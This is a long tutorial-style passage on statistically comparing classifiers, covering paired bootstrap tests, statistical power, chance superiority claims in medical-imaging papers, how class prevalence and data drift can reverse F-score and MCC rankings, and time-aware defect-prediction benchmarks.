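McNemar's test compares only right and wrong answers, so it suits accuracy but not the F-score, MCC or AUC. The paired bootstrap works for all four metrics. It applies the percentile bootstrap to the gap between two models' scores. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses this method to compare classifiers of plant communities. Each time we resample the 500 images, we score both models on the same draw and record A's score minus B's. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences are the ends of an approximate 95% interval for the gap. Using a separate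 draw for each model would discard the pairing and make the interval too wide.

Twice the share of draws in which B ties or beats A serves as a two-sided p-value. In the example, B would tie or beat A in about 26% of draws, which gives a p-value of about 0.53, close to McNemar's. *Multimodality for improved CNN photometric redshifts* (2023), a study of estimating galaxies' distances from images, instead subtracts the observed gap from each resampled difference and counts how many of the results are at least as large as the observed gap. It does this because the resampled differences scatter around the observed gap, whereas a p-value assumes the true gap is zero. If the differences are symmetric around the observed gap, both counts give nearly the same one-sided result.

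Both tests treat the two trained models as fixed. Comparing the methods that produced those models also requires retraining, usually with a corrected t-test over repeated splits.

### How many cases would settle it?

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If A's true advantage is 0.01 and exactly one of the two models is right on 10.2% of images, as in the example, a test on 500 images has a power of about 11%. A non-significant result would then be almost no evidence that the models are equally accurate.

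The number of cases required for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

where d is the share of cases that only one model gets right and δ is the true gap. For d = 0.102 and δ = 0.01, n is about 8,000, or 16 times the existing test set. At about 3,900 images, an observed gap of exactly 0.01 would just be significant. But the observed gap falls below the true one half the time, so a test set of that size has only 50% power.

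| Share of cases only one model gets right | Cases needed for a true gap of 0.01 | Cases needed for a true gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,400 | 600 |
| 10.2% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 31% | 24,000 | 6,100 |

The last row is for two models with accuracies of about 0.85 and 0.84 that never fail on the same image. This is the cautious assumption when nobody knows how much two models will agree, because the share of disagreements is then the sum of their error rates, the largest it can be. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* made this assumption when planning a comparison of two ways to detect malnutrition in cancer patients in Nairobi.

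Significant results from a test with low power can also exaggerate the true gap or favour the wrong model. With 500 images and a true gap of 0.01, an observed gap would have to be at least 0.028 to be significant, so every significant result favouring the better model would show a gap at least 2.8 times too large. About 4% of significant results would favour the worse model.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, with a true gap of 0.02 and models that agree on 90% of 500 cases. The estimated power is about 25%, and statistically significant gaps overstate the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 cases, power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. The paper also examines GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tasks. On its three smallest accuracy tasks, with 147 to 1,821 test cases,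 the average improvement claimed in papers was smaller than the smallest one the test set could reliably detect. For the smallest task, the average claim was 1.7 percentage points, while the smallest reliably detectable improvement was 5.3.

When only published scores are available, the standard error of one model's accuracy can serve as an estimate of the standard error of the paired gap. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the two were usually about the same across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' results on individual questions. In the image example, the two standard errors are 0.014 and 0.016.

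A language model may answer the same question differently on each attempt, so averaging repeated attempts also removes some of the noise without new test cases. For models that solve half the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4. Averaging slightly changes what is measured, from a model's score on a single attempt to its expected score.

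When a second language model grades the answers, the grader can also favour one system over another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used 350,000 such grades to estimate the smallest detectable gap on four sets of questions. At the sets' usual sizes, this gap was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, larger than the median of 60 published improvements, which was 0.28. The nine graders included a deliberately weak one, which probably inflates the detectable gap compared with using only good graders. But the threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so a true gap of that size would reach significance only half the time.

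### False claims in medical imaging

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated how often published claims of superiority could be due to chance. They reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective medical-imaging conference. 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an organ or a tumour. The usual score for segmentation is the Dice coefficient, the F-score calculated over each image's pixels and then averaged over images.

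More than 80% of the papers claimed that their new method was better than earlier ones and highlighted the best score in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test.

The researchers calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was in fact at least as good as the first, given the reported results. This is a Bayesian estimate: it starts from a prior assumption about the true accuracies, here one that favours no value, and updates it with the data. For classification, the calculation has three steps:

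1. Use the reported accuracies, the size of the test set and the share of images that both methods get right to work out how many images only A gets right and how many only B gets right.
2. Draw many random pairs of population shares that are compatible with those two counts.
3. Count the fraction of draws in which B's share is at least as large as A's.

In the 500-image example, the probability of a false claim is 24%. With this prior, that is exactly half the mid-p value from McNemar's test. The probability can't exceed 50%, because A scored higher in the data.

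For segmentation, the calculation uses the mean gap, the number of images and the standard deviation of the paired difference, which comes from the covariance formula at the start of this section.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough detail for the estimate | 43 | 131 |
| Median gap between the top two methods | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
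| Papers with over 5% probability of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with over 30% probability of a false claim | 58% | 25% |
| Test set needed to support a gap of 0.01 | at least 8 times the median | 10 times the median |

Segmentation papers did better despite their smaller test sets, because each segmented image gets a score computed from many pixels, while a classified image is only right or wrong.

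In 86% of the classification papers, the reported evidence leaves more than a one-in-twenty chance that the new method is no better than the runner-up. The claims in those papers may still be true.

The results depend on how much the two methods agree, which papers rarely report, so the researchers estimated it from other data. For classification, they trained five model architectures on 12 medical-imaging tasks, where two models were both right on a median of 67% of images. For segmentation, they used 19 methods from a public competition, whose Dice scores had a median correlation of 0.67. They also estimated many missing standard deviations. Repeating the analysis with the 25th and 75th percentiles of agreement did not change the overall conclusion.

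However, applying one agreement figure to many papers is a weakness. Two methods with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.84 must both be right on at least 69% of images, so 67% is impossible. In such cases the researchers substituted the nearest possible value. At 69%, the two methods never fail on the same image, which is unlikely, since both methods tend to fail on difficult images. This assumption raises the probability of a false claim in the 500-image example from 24% to 34%. The substitution has the opposite effect for less accurate methods. With accuracies of 0.60 and 0.59, the nearest possible value is 59%, which means that A is right on every image that B gets right, and the probability falls below 2%. The 86% could therefore be too high or too low, depending on how accurate the methods in the 43 papers were. The repeat analysis does not fully address this, because all three agreement figures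 are impossibly low for methods with accuracies above about 0.92, and the substitution replaces them with the same number.

Other omissions probably make the estimates too low. The calculation ignores the effect of retraining, and it doesn't correct for the fact that some teams try many models on the same test set and report only the best score.

### Detectable gaps and gaps that matter

With enough test cases, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. GLUE's largest task has 390,965 test cases, and Card and colleagues estimate that it can reliably detect an improvement of 0.11 percentage points. Whether an improvement that small matters depends on how serious the errors are and how difficult or expensive it is to switch methods. The number of cases also matters. A gap of one percentage point would give a hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year 500 more correct readings, which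 may justify replacing its software, but it would give a research group with 300 scans only three more.

Before running the test, it helps to choose the smallest gap that would matter, and afterward to compare the whole confidence interval with it. Suppose a hospital would switch methods only for a gain of at least 0.02. With 500 images, the interval of −0.018 to 0.038 includes both zero and gains well above 0.02, so the hospital can't tell whether A is better than B or whether the gain is large enough to switch. If the gap were still 0.01 with 8,000 images, the interval would be 0.003 to 0.017. A would then be better than B, but not by enough to justify switching.

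Researchers sometimes take this threshold from a pilot study, which can be a mistake. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* compared language models that diagnose emergency intensive-care patients. In a pilot with 30 cases, the specialised model was right 72% of the time and the best general-purpose model 54%. The study used this 18-point gap as its smallest clinically meaningful difference and calculated that it needed 156 cases. But a pilot only estimates how large the gap is, and doctors might well care about a smaller one, such as 5 points. The 18 points also don't match the pilot's own counts. The specialised model alone was right in 7 cases and the general-purpose model alone in 4, a difference of 3 of the 30 cases, or 10 points. Planning for a 10-point gap would take about 440 cases at the study's significance level, which was made stricter to allow for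 six comparisons.

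## How can the better method truly change from one window to the next?

Even with unlimited test cases, one method can be truly better in some windows and worse in others (the method-by-window interaction). A common cause is a change in the share of positives, which can reverse F-score and MCC rankings even when both models behave as before. Another is drift, which hurts some methods more than others, depending on how much old data they train on.

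### The share of positives

Suppose a model flags a fraction t of the positives (its true-positive rate, or recall) and a fraction f of the negatives (its false-positive rate). If a share p of the cases are positive, the true positives make up pt of a large test set, the false negatives p(1 − t), the false positives (1 − p)f and the true negatives (1 − p)(1 − f). Putting these into the formula for the F-score gives

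F = 2pt / (pt + (1 − p)f + p)

For MCC, let q = pt + (1 − p)f be the share of cases that the model flags. The numerator of the MCC formula simplifies to p(1 − p)(t − f), and the four totals under the square root are p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q. This gives

MCC = (t − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Both formulas contain p, so both scores can change while t and f stay the same. Suppose method A produces the model from the 200-case table, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.1. Method B's model finds more positives but raises more false alarms, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.35. The last column is for a rule that labels every case positive.

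| Share of positives | F-score, A | F-score, B | MCC, A | MCC, B | F-score, everything positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

A leads on both metrics when positives are rare, and B leads on both when they are common. To find where the F-score order flips, write r = p/(1 − p) for the odds of a positive case. Dividing the top and bottom of the F-score formula by 1 − p shows that, at any given share, a higher F-score always means a higher value of t/(f + r). When positives are very rare, r is close to zero and the order depends on t/f, which is 6 for A and 2.6 for B. When positives are very common, r is large and the order depends almost entirely on t. The two methods tie when

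r = (t_A × f_B − t_B × f_A) / (t_B − t_A) = (0.21 − 0.09) / 0.30 = 0.4

which corresponds to a share of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

*Never mind the metrics* shows the same result geometrically. In a plot of t against f, all models with the same F-score lie on a straight line, and the lines for different F-scores meet at the point where t = 0 and f = −r. When the share of positives changes, that point moves and the lines tilt, so a model that was above another model's line can end up below it. The order can only change this way when one model has the higher t and the other the lower f, because a model that is better on both rates has the higher F-score at every share of positives.

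MCC flips at a different point, about 37% positives, so the two metrics disagree between 29% and 37%. The difference t − f is 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B at any share of positives. A can lead on MCC only because of the square root, which is larger for models whose predictions are lopsided. With 20% positives, A flags 20% of the cases and its square root is 1.00, while B flags 46% and its square root is 0.80. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) objects to this factor because lopsided predictions are not necessarily better. It recommends expected cost instead, which requires the user to set a cost for each type of error.

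*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) proves that MCC depends on the share of positives, despite its reputation for coping with unbalanced classes. In *Mind your prevalence!* (2024), Guesné, Hanser and colleagues use invented data for a model that predicts a chemical's activity to show how misleading the result can be. They remove 1,000 of the 2,000 test compounds because these are too unlike the training data. On the rest, t rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and f falls from 0.15 to 0.11, so the model is better on both rates. But its MCC drops from 0.520 to 0.377, because the share of positives rises from 60% to 90%. They say the same can happen with test data that arrive over time.

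### Is the reversal real?

Such a reversal can be a real change in which method is better, rather than an artefact of the metric. Suppose one window has 1,000 cases, 40 of them positive. A finds 24 of the positives and raises 96 false alarms, while B finds 36 and raises 336, or 20 extra false alarms for each extra positive. If a second window of 1,000 cases has 500 positives and each method's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, B finds 150 more positives than A and raises only 125 more false alarms. Someone who has to check every flagged case could reasonably prefer A in the first window and B in the second.

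The share of positives in a test set is often arbitrary, though. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* gives the example of medical studies in which physicians supply data on a limited number of sick patients, so the share depends on how many healthy people the researchers add for comparison. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that researchers could even pick the share at which their own classifier wins.

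They also show that rankings can reverse even when the metric covers every cut-off. For example, two classifiers can swap places on PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, when the share of positives falls from 10% to 0.1%.

A rule that labels everything positive has t = f = 1, so its F-score is 2p/(1 + p). Some defect-prediction studies use software releases in which the share of positive cases ranges from 4% to 99%, and over that range the rule's F-score rises from 0.08 to 0.995. It is higher than A's when more than 56% of cases are positive, and higher than B's when more than 85% are. B's F-score of 0.93 in the last row of the table is therefore worse than the score from labeling everything positive without a model. The rule's MCC is undefined because 1 − q is zero, and researchers usually set the MCC to 0 in this case.

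### Scoring every window at the same share

Since t and f don't depend on p, we can measure them in each window and calculate the F-score for any share. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models' behaviour, uses this calibrated F-score with a fixed reference share. Guesné and colleagues recommend 50% as the reference share for MCC and other metrics.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that the F-score is unreliable for choosing a language model to grade other models' answers, because the score depends on the mix of good and bad answers in the test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of t and 1 − f, so it is 0.75 for A and 0.775 for B at every share.

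These scores remove the reversals, but the choice of reference share can decide the winner. A has the higher F-score in every window when the score is calibrated to 20% positives, but B has the higher F-score in every window when it is calibrated to 50%, and B also has the higher balanced accuracy throughout. The natural reference is the share of positives we expect where the model will be used. If that share is unknown, it is better to follow Brabec and colleagues' suggestion and plot each method's F-score against the share of positives, so that readers can see where the lines cross.

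Recalculating is also better than discarding cases until the test set has the desired share of positives. To get 4% positives from a test set with 500 positives and 500 negatives, we would have to discard all but 21 of the positives, which would raise the standard error of A's t from 0.022 to 0.107.

A recalculated score is still only as accurate as the estimates of t and f. Brabec and colleagues use a hypothetical classifier with t = 0.6 and f = 0.001. If one case in 1,000 is positive, its precision is 0.38. On 5,000 negatives it would make about five false alarms on average, but chance could easily produce two or eight, and the recalculated precision would then be 0.60 or 0.27.

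The calculation also assumes that t and f stay fixed when the share changes, but they may not. A method retrained on data with fewer positives usually outputs lower probabilities, so it flags fewer cases at the same cut-off. In the simulations in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, the true-positive rate fell and the true-negative rate rose as positives became rarer. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* recalculates its F-score for shares from 5% to 15% with fixed rates, but cautions that the recalculation does not replace testing on patients from other places.

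Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose 5% of the negatives are mislabelled as positive, and these errors are unrelated to the model's own. A's measured recall would be 0.58 when 50% of cases are truly positive, 0.52 when 20% are, and 0.24 when 2% are, because the mislabelled negatives then outnumber the real positives. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* found that a model with a recall and specificity of 0.8 can have an MCC close to zero when the labels are imperfect and one class is very rare.

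### What AUC hides

AUC compares a random positive case with a random negative one, so the number of cases in each class doesn't affect its true value. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) makes the same point about the whole ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. Each rate is a proportion within one class, so the true AUC is the same with 4% positives as with 99% if the model's outputs for each class keep the same distribution.

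The distribution of outputs may change between windows. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 on a window with 160 negatives, and the next window adds 160 more that are so obvious that the model ranks them below every positive. Its AUC rises to 0.90, although the model is no better at the difficult cases.

AUC also ignores the cut-off. If all of a model's outputs drop by 0.1 from one year to the next, their order stays the same and so does the AUC. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags fewer cases and may miss many more positives. Two methods with equal AUCs in both years can therefore swap places on the F-score if only one method's outputs drop.

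AUC also doesn't show which method is more useful at a particular share of positives. For a model that outputs only yes or no, AUC equals (1 + t − f)/2, the same as balanced accuracy. B therefore beats A on AUC even with 4% positives, where B raises 20 more false alarms for each extra positive it finds. Brabec and colleagues add that parts of the ROC curve with a very high f can dominate the AUC, although nobody would use a model there.

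### Why old training data can help or hurt

A change in the share of positives can reverse a ranking even if the models stay the same. Over longer periods, researchers usually retrain their models as new data arrive, and must decide how far back the training data should go. A longer history gives the method more examples, but some of them may be out of date.

The simplest case is a sudden break. Suppose we want to estimate the average of some quantity that jumped by 0.4 ten observations ago, and that individual observations have a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared error of our estimate is its squared bias plus its variance:

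| Older observations added to the 10 recent ones | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| 90 | 0.130 | 0.010 | 0.140 |

Using a few outdated observations is better than using none, and much better than using all of them. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove a similar result for regression. The best share of pre-break data is larger when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, or when the data became noisier at the break. The proof assumes that the predictors are unrelated to the errors at every date, which Pesaran and Timmermann acknowledge is often unrealistic.

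*Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) studies relationships that change smoothly over time. With T observations in total, the best number to train on grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so it becomes a smaller fraction of the data as T grows. With eight times as much data, for example, the best training history is only four times as long.

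In both papers, the type of model is fixed. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, let it vary. They prove an upper bound on a model's prediction error that has three terms:

- **Misspecification**: the error of the best possible model of that type. Complex models usually have less of it.
- **Statistical uncertainty**: the error from learning on limited data. It is larger for complex models and shrinks with a longer history.
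- **Drift**: the largest difference between today's data distribution and that of any period in the training history. It can only grow as the history gets longer.

A complex model needs more data to control its statistical uncertainty, so it has to use older data and is more exposed to drift. In one example, the outcome depends on the input through a straight line whose slope drifts by η per period, plus a wave of height γ. A linear model can't capture the wave, so it always has an error of about γ². A flexible model can capture it but needs a longer history. If η is 0.0001, the best history length is about 100 observations for the linear model and 250 for the flexible one, ignoring constant factors. The flexible model has the better error bound only if η is below about γ⁵, so halving γ lowers this threshold by a factor of 32.

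### When the complex model wins

Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, wrote the error directly as a function of the training history. If a model trains on the most recent h observations, its expected squared error, apart from unavoidable noise, is approximately

constant + V/h + Wh²

V/h is the statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the training history h gets longer. Wh² is the squared error from drift. The average training observation is about h/2 periods old, so if the true relationship changes at a steady rate, the model's error from being out of date is proportional to h, and its squared error to h². The full formula also has a term proportional to h, which the example below leaves out.

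Suppose a complex model can represent patterns that a simple model can't, which makes its constant 0.06 lower. It also has 2/h more error from statistical uncertainty and 0.000002h² more from drift.

| Training history (h) | Extra uncertainty | Extra drift cost | Total extra cost | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 | Simple |
| 80 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.038 | Complex |
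| 250 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.133 | Simple |

The complex model is better when the total extra penalty is below 0.06, which is when h is between about 35 and 153. If the training set starts empty and gains one observation a week, the simple model is better for the first eight months, the complex model for about the next two years, and then the simple model again. The ranking would reverse twice across evaluation windows in these three periods, even with unlimited test data.

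The extra error is lowest at about 79 observations, where it is 0.038. A complex model with a smaller built-in advantage than this would never win. Changes in the data can also eliminate the range of sample sizes where the complex model is ahead. Doubling the noise variance doubles the uncertainty term, and doubling the speed of drift quadruples the drift term. Either change raises the lowest possible extra error to exactly 0.06, so the complex model would never be ahead.

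This pattern depends on drift harming the complex model more, which Song and Ding point out need not be true. Ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large coefficients, reduces the influence of inputs that vary little, so drift in those inputs has less effect. In one simulation, they applied the same drift to an input with a variance of either 1 or 0.004. When the training history grew from 16 to 256 observations, the model's R² (defined below) fell from 0.57 to −2.37 in the first case but rose from 0.60 to 0.67 in the second.

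Balancing the uncertainty term against the drift term implies that the best history length is proportional to the speed of drift to the power −2/3. This matches Inoue and colleagues' rule, since a smooth change spread over T periods has a speed proportional to 1/T. In another simulation, Song and Ding made the drift eight times as fast, and the best history for ridge regression fell from 128 to 32 observations, the factor of four that the theory predicts.

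They also compared a linear model with one that includes squares and products of the inputs. With gradual drift, a strong interaction between two inputs and a lot of noise, the linear model was better with up to 64 observations, and the complex one was better from 128 to 256, the longest history they tried. The comparison therefore shows the lower boundary that the theory predicts but not the upper one.

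### The test on stock returns

Song and Ding then used real data, the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios above the risk-free interest rate. Their abstract mentions 14 models, but the results list 13, from ridge regression to neural networks. At the start of each month from January 1990 to November 2016, they retrained every model on the previous 16 months, the previous 64 months or all the data since September 1987. They repeated the training six times with different random seeds and random samples of the training days.

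The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast that is always zero. These are six of the models:

| Model | 16 months | 64 months | All history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.355 | 0.337 | 0.295 |
| Ridge regression, tuned penalty | 0.352 | 0.367 | 0.360 |
| Ridge regression, fixed light penalty | −0.091 | 0.326 | 0.339 |
| XGBoost (adds decision trees one after another) | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.323 |
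| XGBoost, 60 days of inputs | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.315 |
| Transformer (a neural network), 60 days of inputs | 0.271 | 0.297 | 0.320 |

The random forest is ahead of tuned ridge regression with 16 months of training data but well behind it with the full history. XGBoost with 60 days of inputs beats the transformer when both are trained on the two shorter histories but loses to it on the longest.

To explain such reversals, Song and Ding split R² into parts. Let ȳ be the average forecast over the six repetitions. Its alignment a is the cosine of the angle between ȳ and the true returns, so it measures whether the forecasts point in the right direction. Its aggressiveness g is the size of ȳ relative to the size of the returns. The instability u is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from ȳ, relative to the squared size of the returns. Expanding the squared error gives exactly

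R² = 2ag − g² − u

which we can rewrite as a² − (g − a)² − u. The first term is the best score that a forecast with this alignment could reach, the second is the penalty for forecasts that are too large or too small, and the third is the penalty for instability. Averaging the six forecasts removes the instability penalty, which raised the 16-month random forest from 0.355 to 0.371.

Their abstract says that surges in aggressiveness cause the rank reversals. This fits the lightly penalized ridge model, which loses to XGBoost with 16 months of data and beats it with the full history. With 16 months, its forecasts were much too large, which worsened its result by 0.19, and instability worsened it by another 0.16. With the full history, both effects almost disappeared. But the explanation doesn't fit the random forest, whose forecasts were almost exactly the right size with both histories and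 whose instability barely changed. The random forest's drop came from its alignment, which fell from 0.61 to 0.56, while that of tuned ridge regression stayed at about 0.60.

At 16 months, the random forest leads tuned ridge regression by only 0.3549 to 0.3515, and their 95% intervals overlap. The intervals account for variation from random seeds and the sampling of training days, but not from the choice of test days, and the paper includes no test of whether two models are equally accurate. Song and Ding tuned ridge regression but used fixed settings for the forest, so the comparison mixes differences in tuning with differences in complexity.

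The scores are also surprisingly high for forecasts of daily returns. The paper pairs each day's predictors with the same day's return, and describes only the industries' own past returns as previous-day data. The models may therefore be using a day's market movements to explain part of that day's returns. In a second test on next-day returns of individual stocks from 2021 to 2024, there was no reversal. XGBoost led with every combination of history and inputs, but its R² was slightly below zero, so always forecasting a return of zero would have been more accurate.

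The reversals in the first test are between training histories, and the test period is always the same. Capponi and colleagues compared models across evaluation windows, using the same 17 industries. For each year from 1990 to 2016, they counted the industries in which each of three models had the highest R²: ridge regression on the latest 64 months, a random forest on the same months, and a random forest on all the data. The best model varied from year to year. In the period's three recessions, ridge regression beat the full-history forest in more than half of the industries, as we would expect if old data are least useful when the economy changes suddenly. But the industries' returns tend to move together, so this majority is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

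If the best combination of model and history changes over time, it makes sense to choose it again as new data arrive. Capponi and colleagues' procedure does this by comparing candidates in pairs on recent data, with a separate look-back period for each pair, and eliminating the losers. Its R² over the whole period was 0.049, 14% higher than that of the best fixed training window. In the 1990 recession, it scored 0.027, while the shortest fixed window scored 0.009 and the longer ones scored below zero. But it was only slightly better than the best long window in the recessions of 2001 (0.125 against 0.117) and 2008 (0.041 against 0.039).

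## What happened when defect predictors were ranked window by window?

A defect predictor estimates which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs, so that testers can check those parts first. It learns from a project's past data, such as which files developers repaired, how long each file is and how often people edited it. Many studies tested predictors on one period and reported the results as if they held for any other. Researchers later began to ask about "conclusion stability", meaning whether a finding still holds when the data, settings or period change.

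Bangash and colleagues cite a decade of earlier work that raised this concern. In 2011, Menzies and co-workers reached inconsistent conclusions on different clusters of cases within the same data. Tantithamthavorn and co-workers later showed that mislabelled bug reports, the validation procedure and the tuning of a model's settings can each change the results of a defect-prediction study. In 2017, McIntosh and Kamei found that models for predicting which code changes introduce bugs can become less accurate as a project ages.

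### One predictor over six years

The most detailed early evidence on how time affects defect prediction comes from Ekanayake, Tappolet and colleagues' *Time variance and defect prediction in software projects* (2011). They collected more than six years of records from four open-source projects (Eclipse, Netbeans, Mozilla and Open Office), about 52,000 files in total. They trained decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of simple tests, on data from past months to predict which files would have bugs in a later month. For each target month, they tried every length of training history from two months to the longest available.

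For Eclipse, the average AUC was about 0.9 when the target was April 2005 and about 0.6 when it was August 2003. That gap is too large to be sampling noise. About one file in 21 was defective in these projects, or roughly 470 of Eclipse's 9,948 files, so Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.014 for an AUC of 0.6. The best training history was usually neither the longest nor the shortest, as we would expect if adding older data improves predictions at first and then worsens them.

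Their significance test adds nothing to this evidence. They calculated the variance of the AUC for each target month, sorted the months by variance, and tested whether the top and bottom halves differed. Sorting makes the halves differ even when the numbers are random.

They also trained models on two months of data and tested them on later and later months. Old data sometimes stayed useful for a long time. In Mozilla, one stable period ran from May 2001 to November 2004, while Eclipse had a shorter one from April 2002 to July 2003. AUC tended to fall when more people were editing the code than in the training period. In Eclipse, ten extra authors were associated with a drop of about 0.065, but the effect was about a tenth as large in the other projects. The number of authors changed by similar amounts in months when accuracy held up, so it could not predict a drop on its own.

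Ekanayake and colleagues used one type of model, so their results are about scores and not rankings.

### A benchmark and its correction

In a separate study, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski re-implemented 24 methods for cross-project defect prediction, in which a model learns from some projects and predicts bugs in others. They ranked the methods on five public datasets by F-score, MCC, AUC and the G-measure, which is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of clean cases that the model correctly classifies as clean. They did not take time into account.

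In July 2017, almost as soon as a benchmark of cross-project defect prediction methods appeared online, a reader noticed that one method ranked below another despite having a higher average AUC. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) explain in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* that they had mistaken a rescaled test statistic in a statistics package's output for each method's average rank. On the largest dataset, the mistake squeezed 135 combinations of method and learning algorithm onto a scale about a fifth as wide as the right one, so the analysis grouped many of them as equals.

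Fixing the error changed the ranking, even though the raw scores stayed the same. The method CamargoCruz09 remained first. A random forest trained on the target project's own data rose from the middle to a close second, and two methods, Watanabe08 and Menzies11, fell far. For many methods, the best learning algorithm also changed, usually from decision trees or logistic regression to naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier.

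### How Bangash and colleagues put time into the benchmark

Bangash and colleagues asked whether the benchmark's conclusions would hold if every model learned only from the past. The benchmark used cross-validation that ignored dates, so a model could learn from a 2010 release and predict bugs in a 2009 release. Researchers call this "time travel". With three releases from three different years, there are six ways to train on one and test on another, and three of them involve time travel.

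They chose five of the 24 methods, two from the top of the ranking, two from the middle and one from the bottom. The methods differ in how they prepare the data before a learning algorithm sees them:

| Method | Place in the benchmark, according to Bangash and colleagues | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| CamargoCruz09 | Top | Takes logarithms and shifts the medians of the two projects into line |
| Watanabe08 | Top | Rescales each measurement so that both projects have the same average |
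| Amasaki15 | Middle | Takes logarithms and drops measurements and cases that are unlike the rest |
| Ma12 | Middle | Gives more weight to training cases that resemble the test project |
| Nam15 | Bottom | Assigns its own labels by counting how many of a case's measurements are above the median |

They used decision trees throughout, citing the benchmark result that all five methods worked best with them. Their choices of methods and of decision trees both match the uncorrected ranking. In Herbold and colleagues' correction, Watanabe08 is no longer near the top, and none of the five methods works best with decision trees. Naive Bayes is best for four of them, and logistic regression is best for Nam15.

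The data come from the Jureczko collection, where each case is a Java class (a unit of code), described by 20 measurements such as size and complexity. Only its open-source projects had release dates that the researchers could recover. They sorted these releases by date, from November 1999 to February 2009, and put them into six-month buckets. At each split point between two buckets, they trained on the past, skipped one bucket and tested on what came after. The gap gives developers time to find and fix bugs in the training releases. Four configurations determine how much past and future to use. Suppose the split comes after bucket 8 and the window size is three buckets:

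| Configuration | Training buckets | Test buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-constant (CC) | 6 to 8 | 10 to 12 |
| Increasing-constant (IC) | 1 to 8 | 10 to 12 |
| Constant-increasing (CI) | 6 to 8 | 10 to 19 |
| Increasing-increasing (II) | 1 to 8 | 10 to 19 |

They repeated this for every split point and, except in II, for every window size. If a project appeared in the training data, they removed it from the test data. They scored each model on each test release and averaged the scores. For comparison, they re-ran the benchmark's cross-validation on the same open-source releases.

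The paper is inconsistent about the size of the experiment. The text gives 33 releases, but the table lists 43 from 14 projects, with a date and size for each. The text also gives 18 buckets, while a figure caption gives 19. Nineteen fits better because, with a one-bucket gap, it leaves 17 split points, the number in the paper's plots of the rankings. The paper also gives about 18,000 training and test pairs for each method in one place and 976 models in another. Seventeen split points and at most 19 window sizes allow no more than 986 combinations, so 976 is the plausible number of models. The larger number may count each tested release separately.

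### Scores and ranks

The table gives each method's mean score over the four configurations, with the lowest and highest standard deviation from any single configuration in brackets.

| Method | F-score | MCC | AUC | G-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam15 | 0.487 (0.054–0.072) | 0.230 (0.026–0.040) | 0.637 (0.014–0.021) | 0.583 (0.041–0.058) |
| Watanabe08 | 0.373 (0.077–0.089) | 0.126 (0.050–0.063) | 0.559 (0.038–0.046) | 0.504 (0.103–0.123) |
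| Ma12 | 0.370 (0.078–0.085) | 0.138 (0.043–0.051) | 0.577 (0.024–0.036) | 0.496 (0.093–0.116) |
| Amasaki15 | 0.368 (0.071–0.085) | 0.148 (0.045–0.055) | 0.571 (0.034–0.045) | 0.489 (0.092–0.113) |
| CamargoCruz09 | 0.345 (0.073–0.091) | 0.116 (0.055–0.064) | 0.553 (0.034–0.042) | 0.467 (0.102–0.121) |

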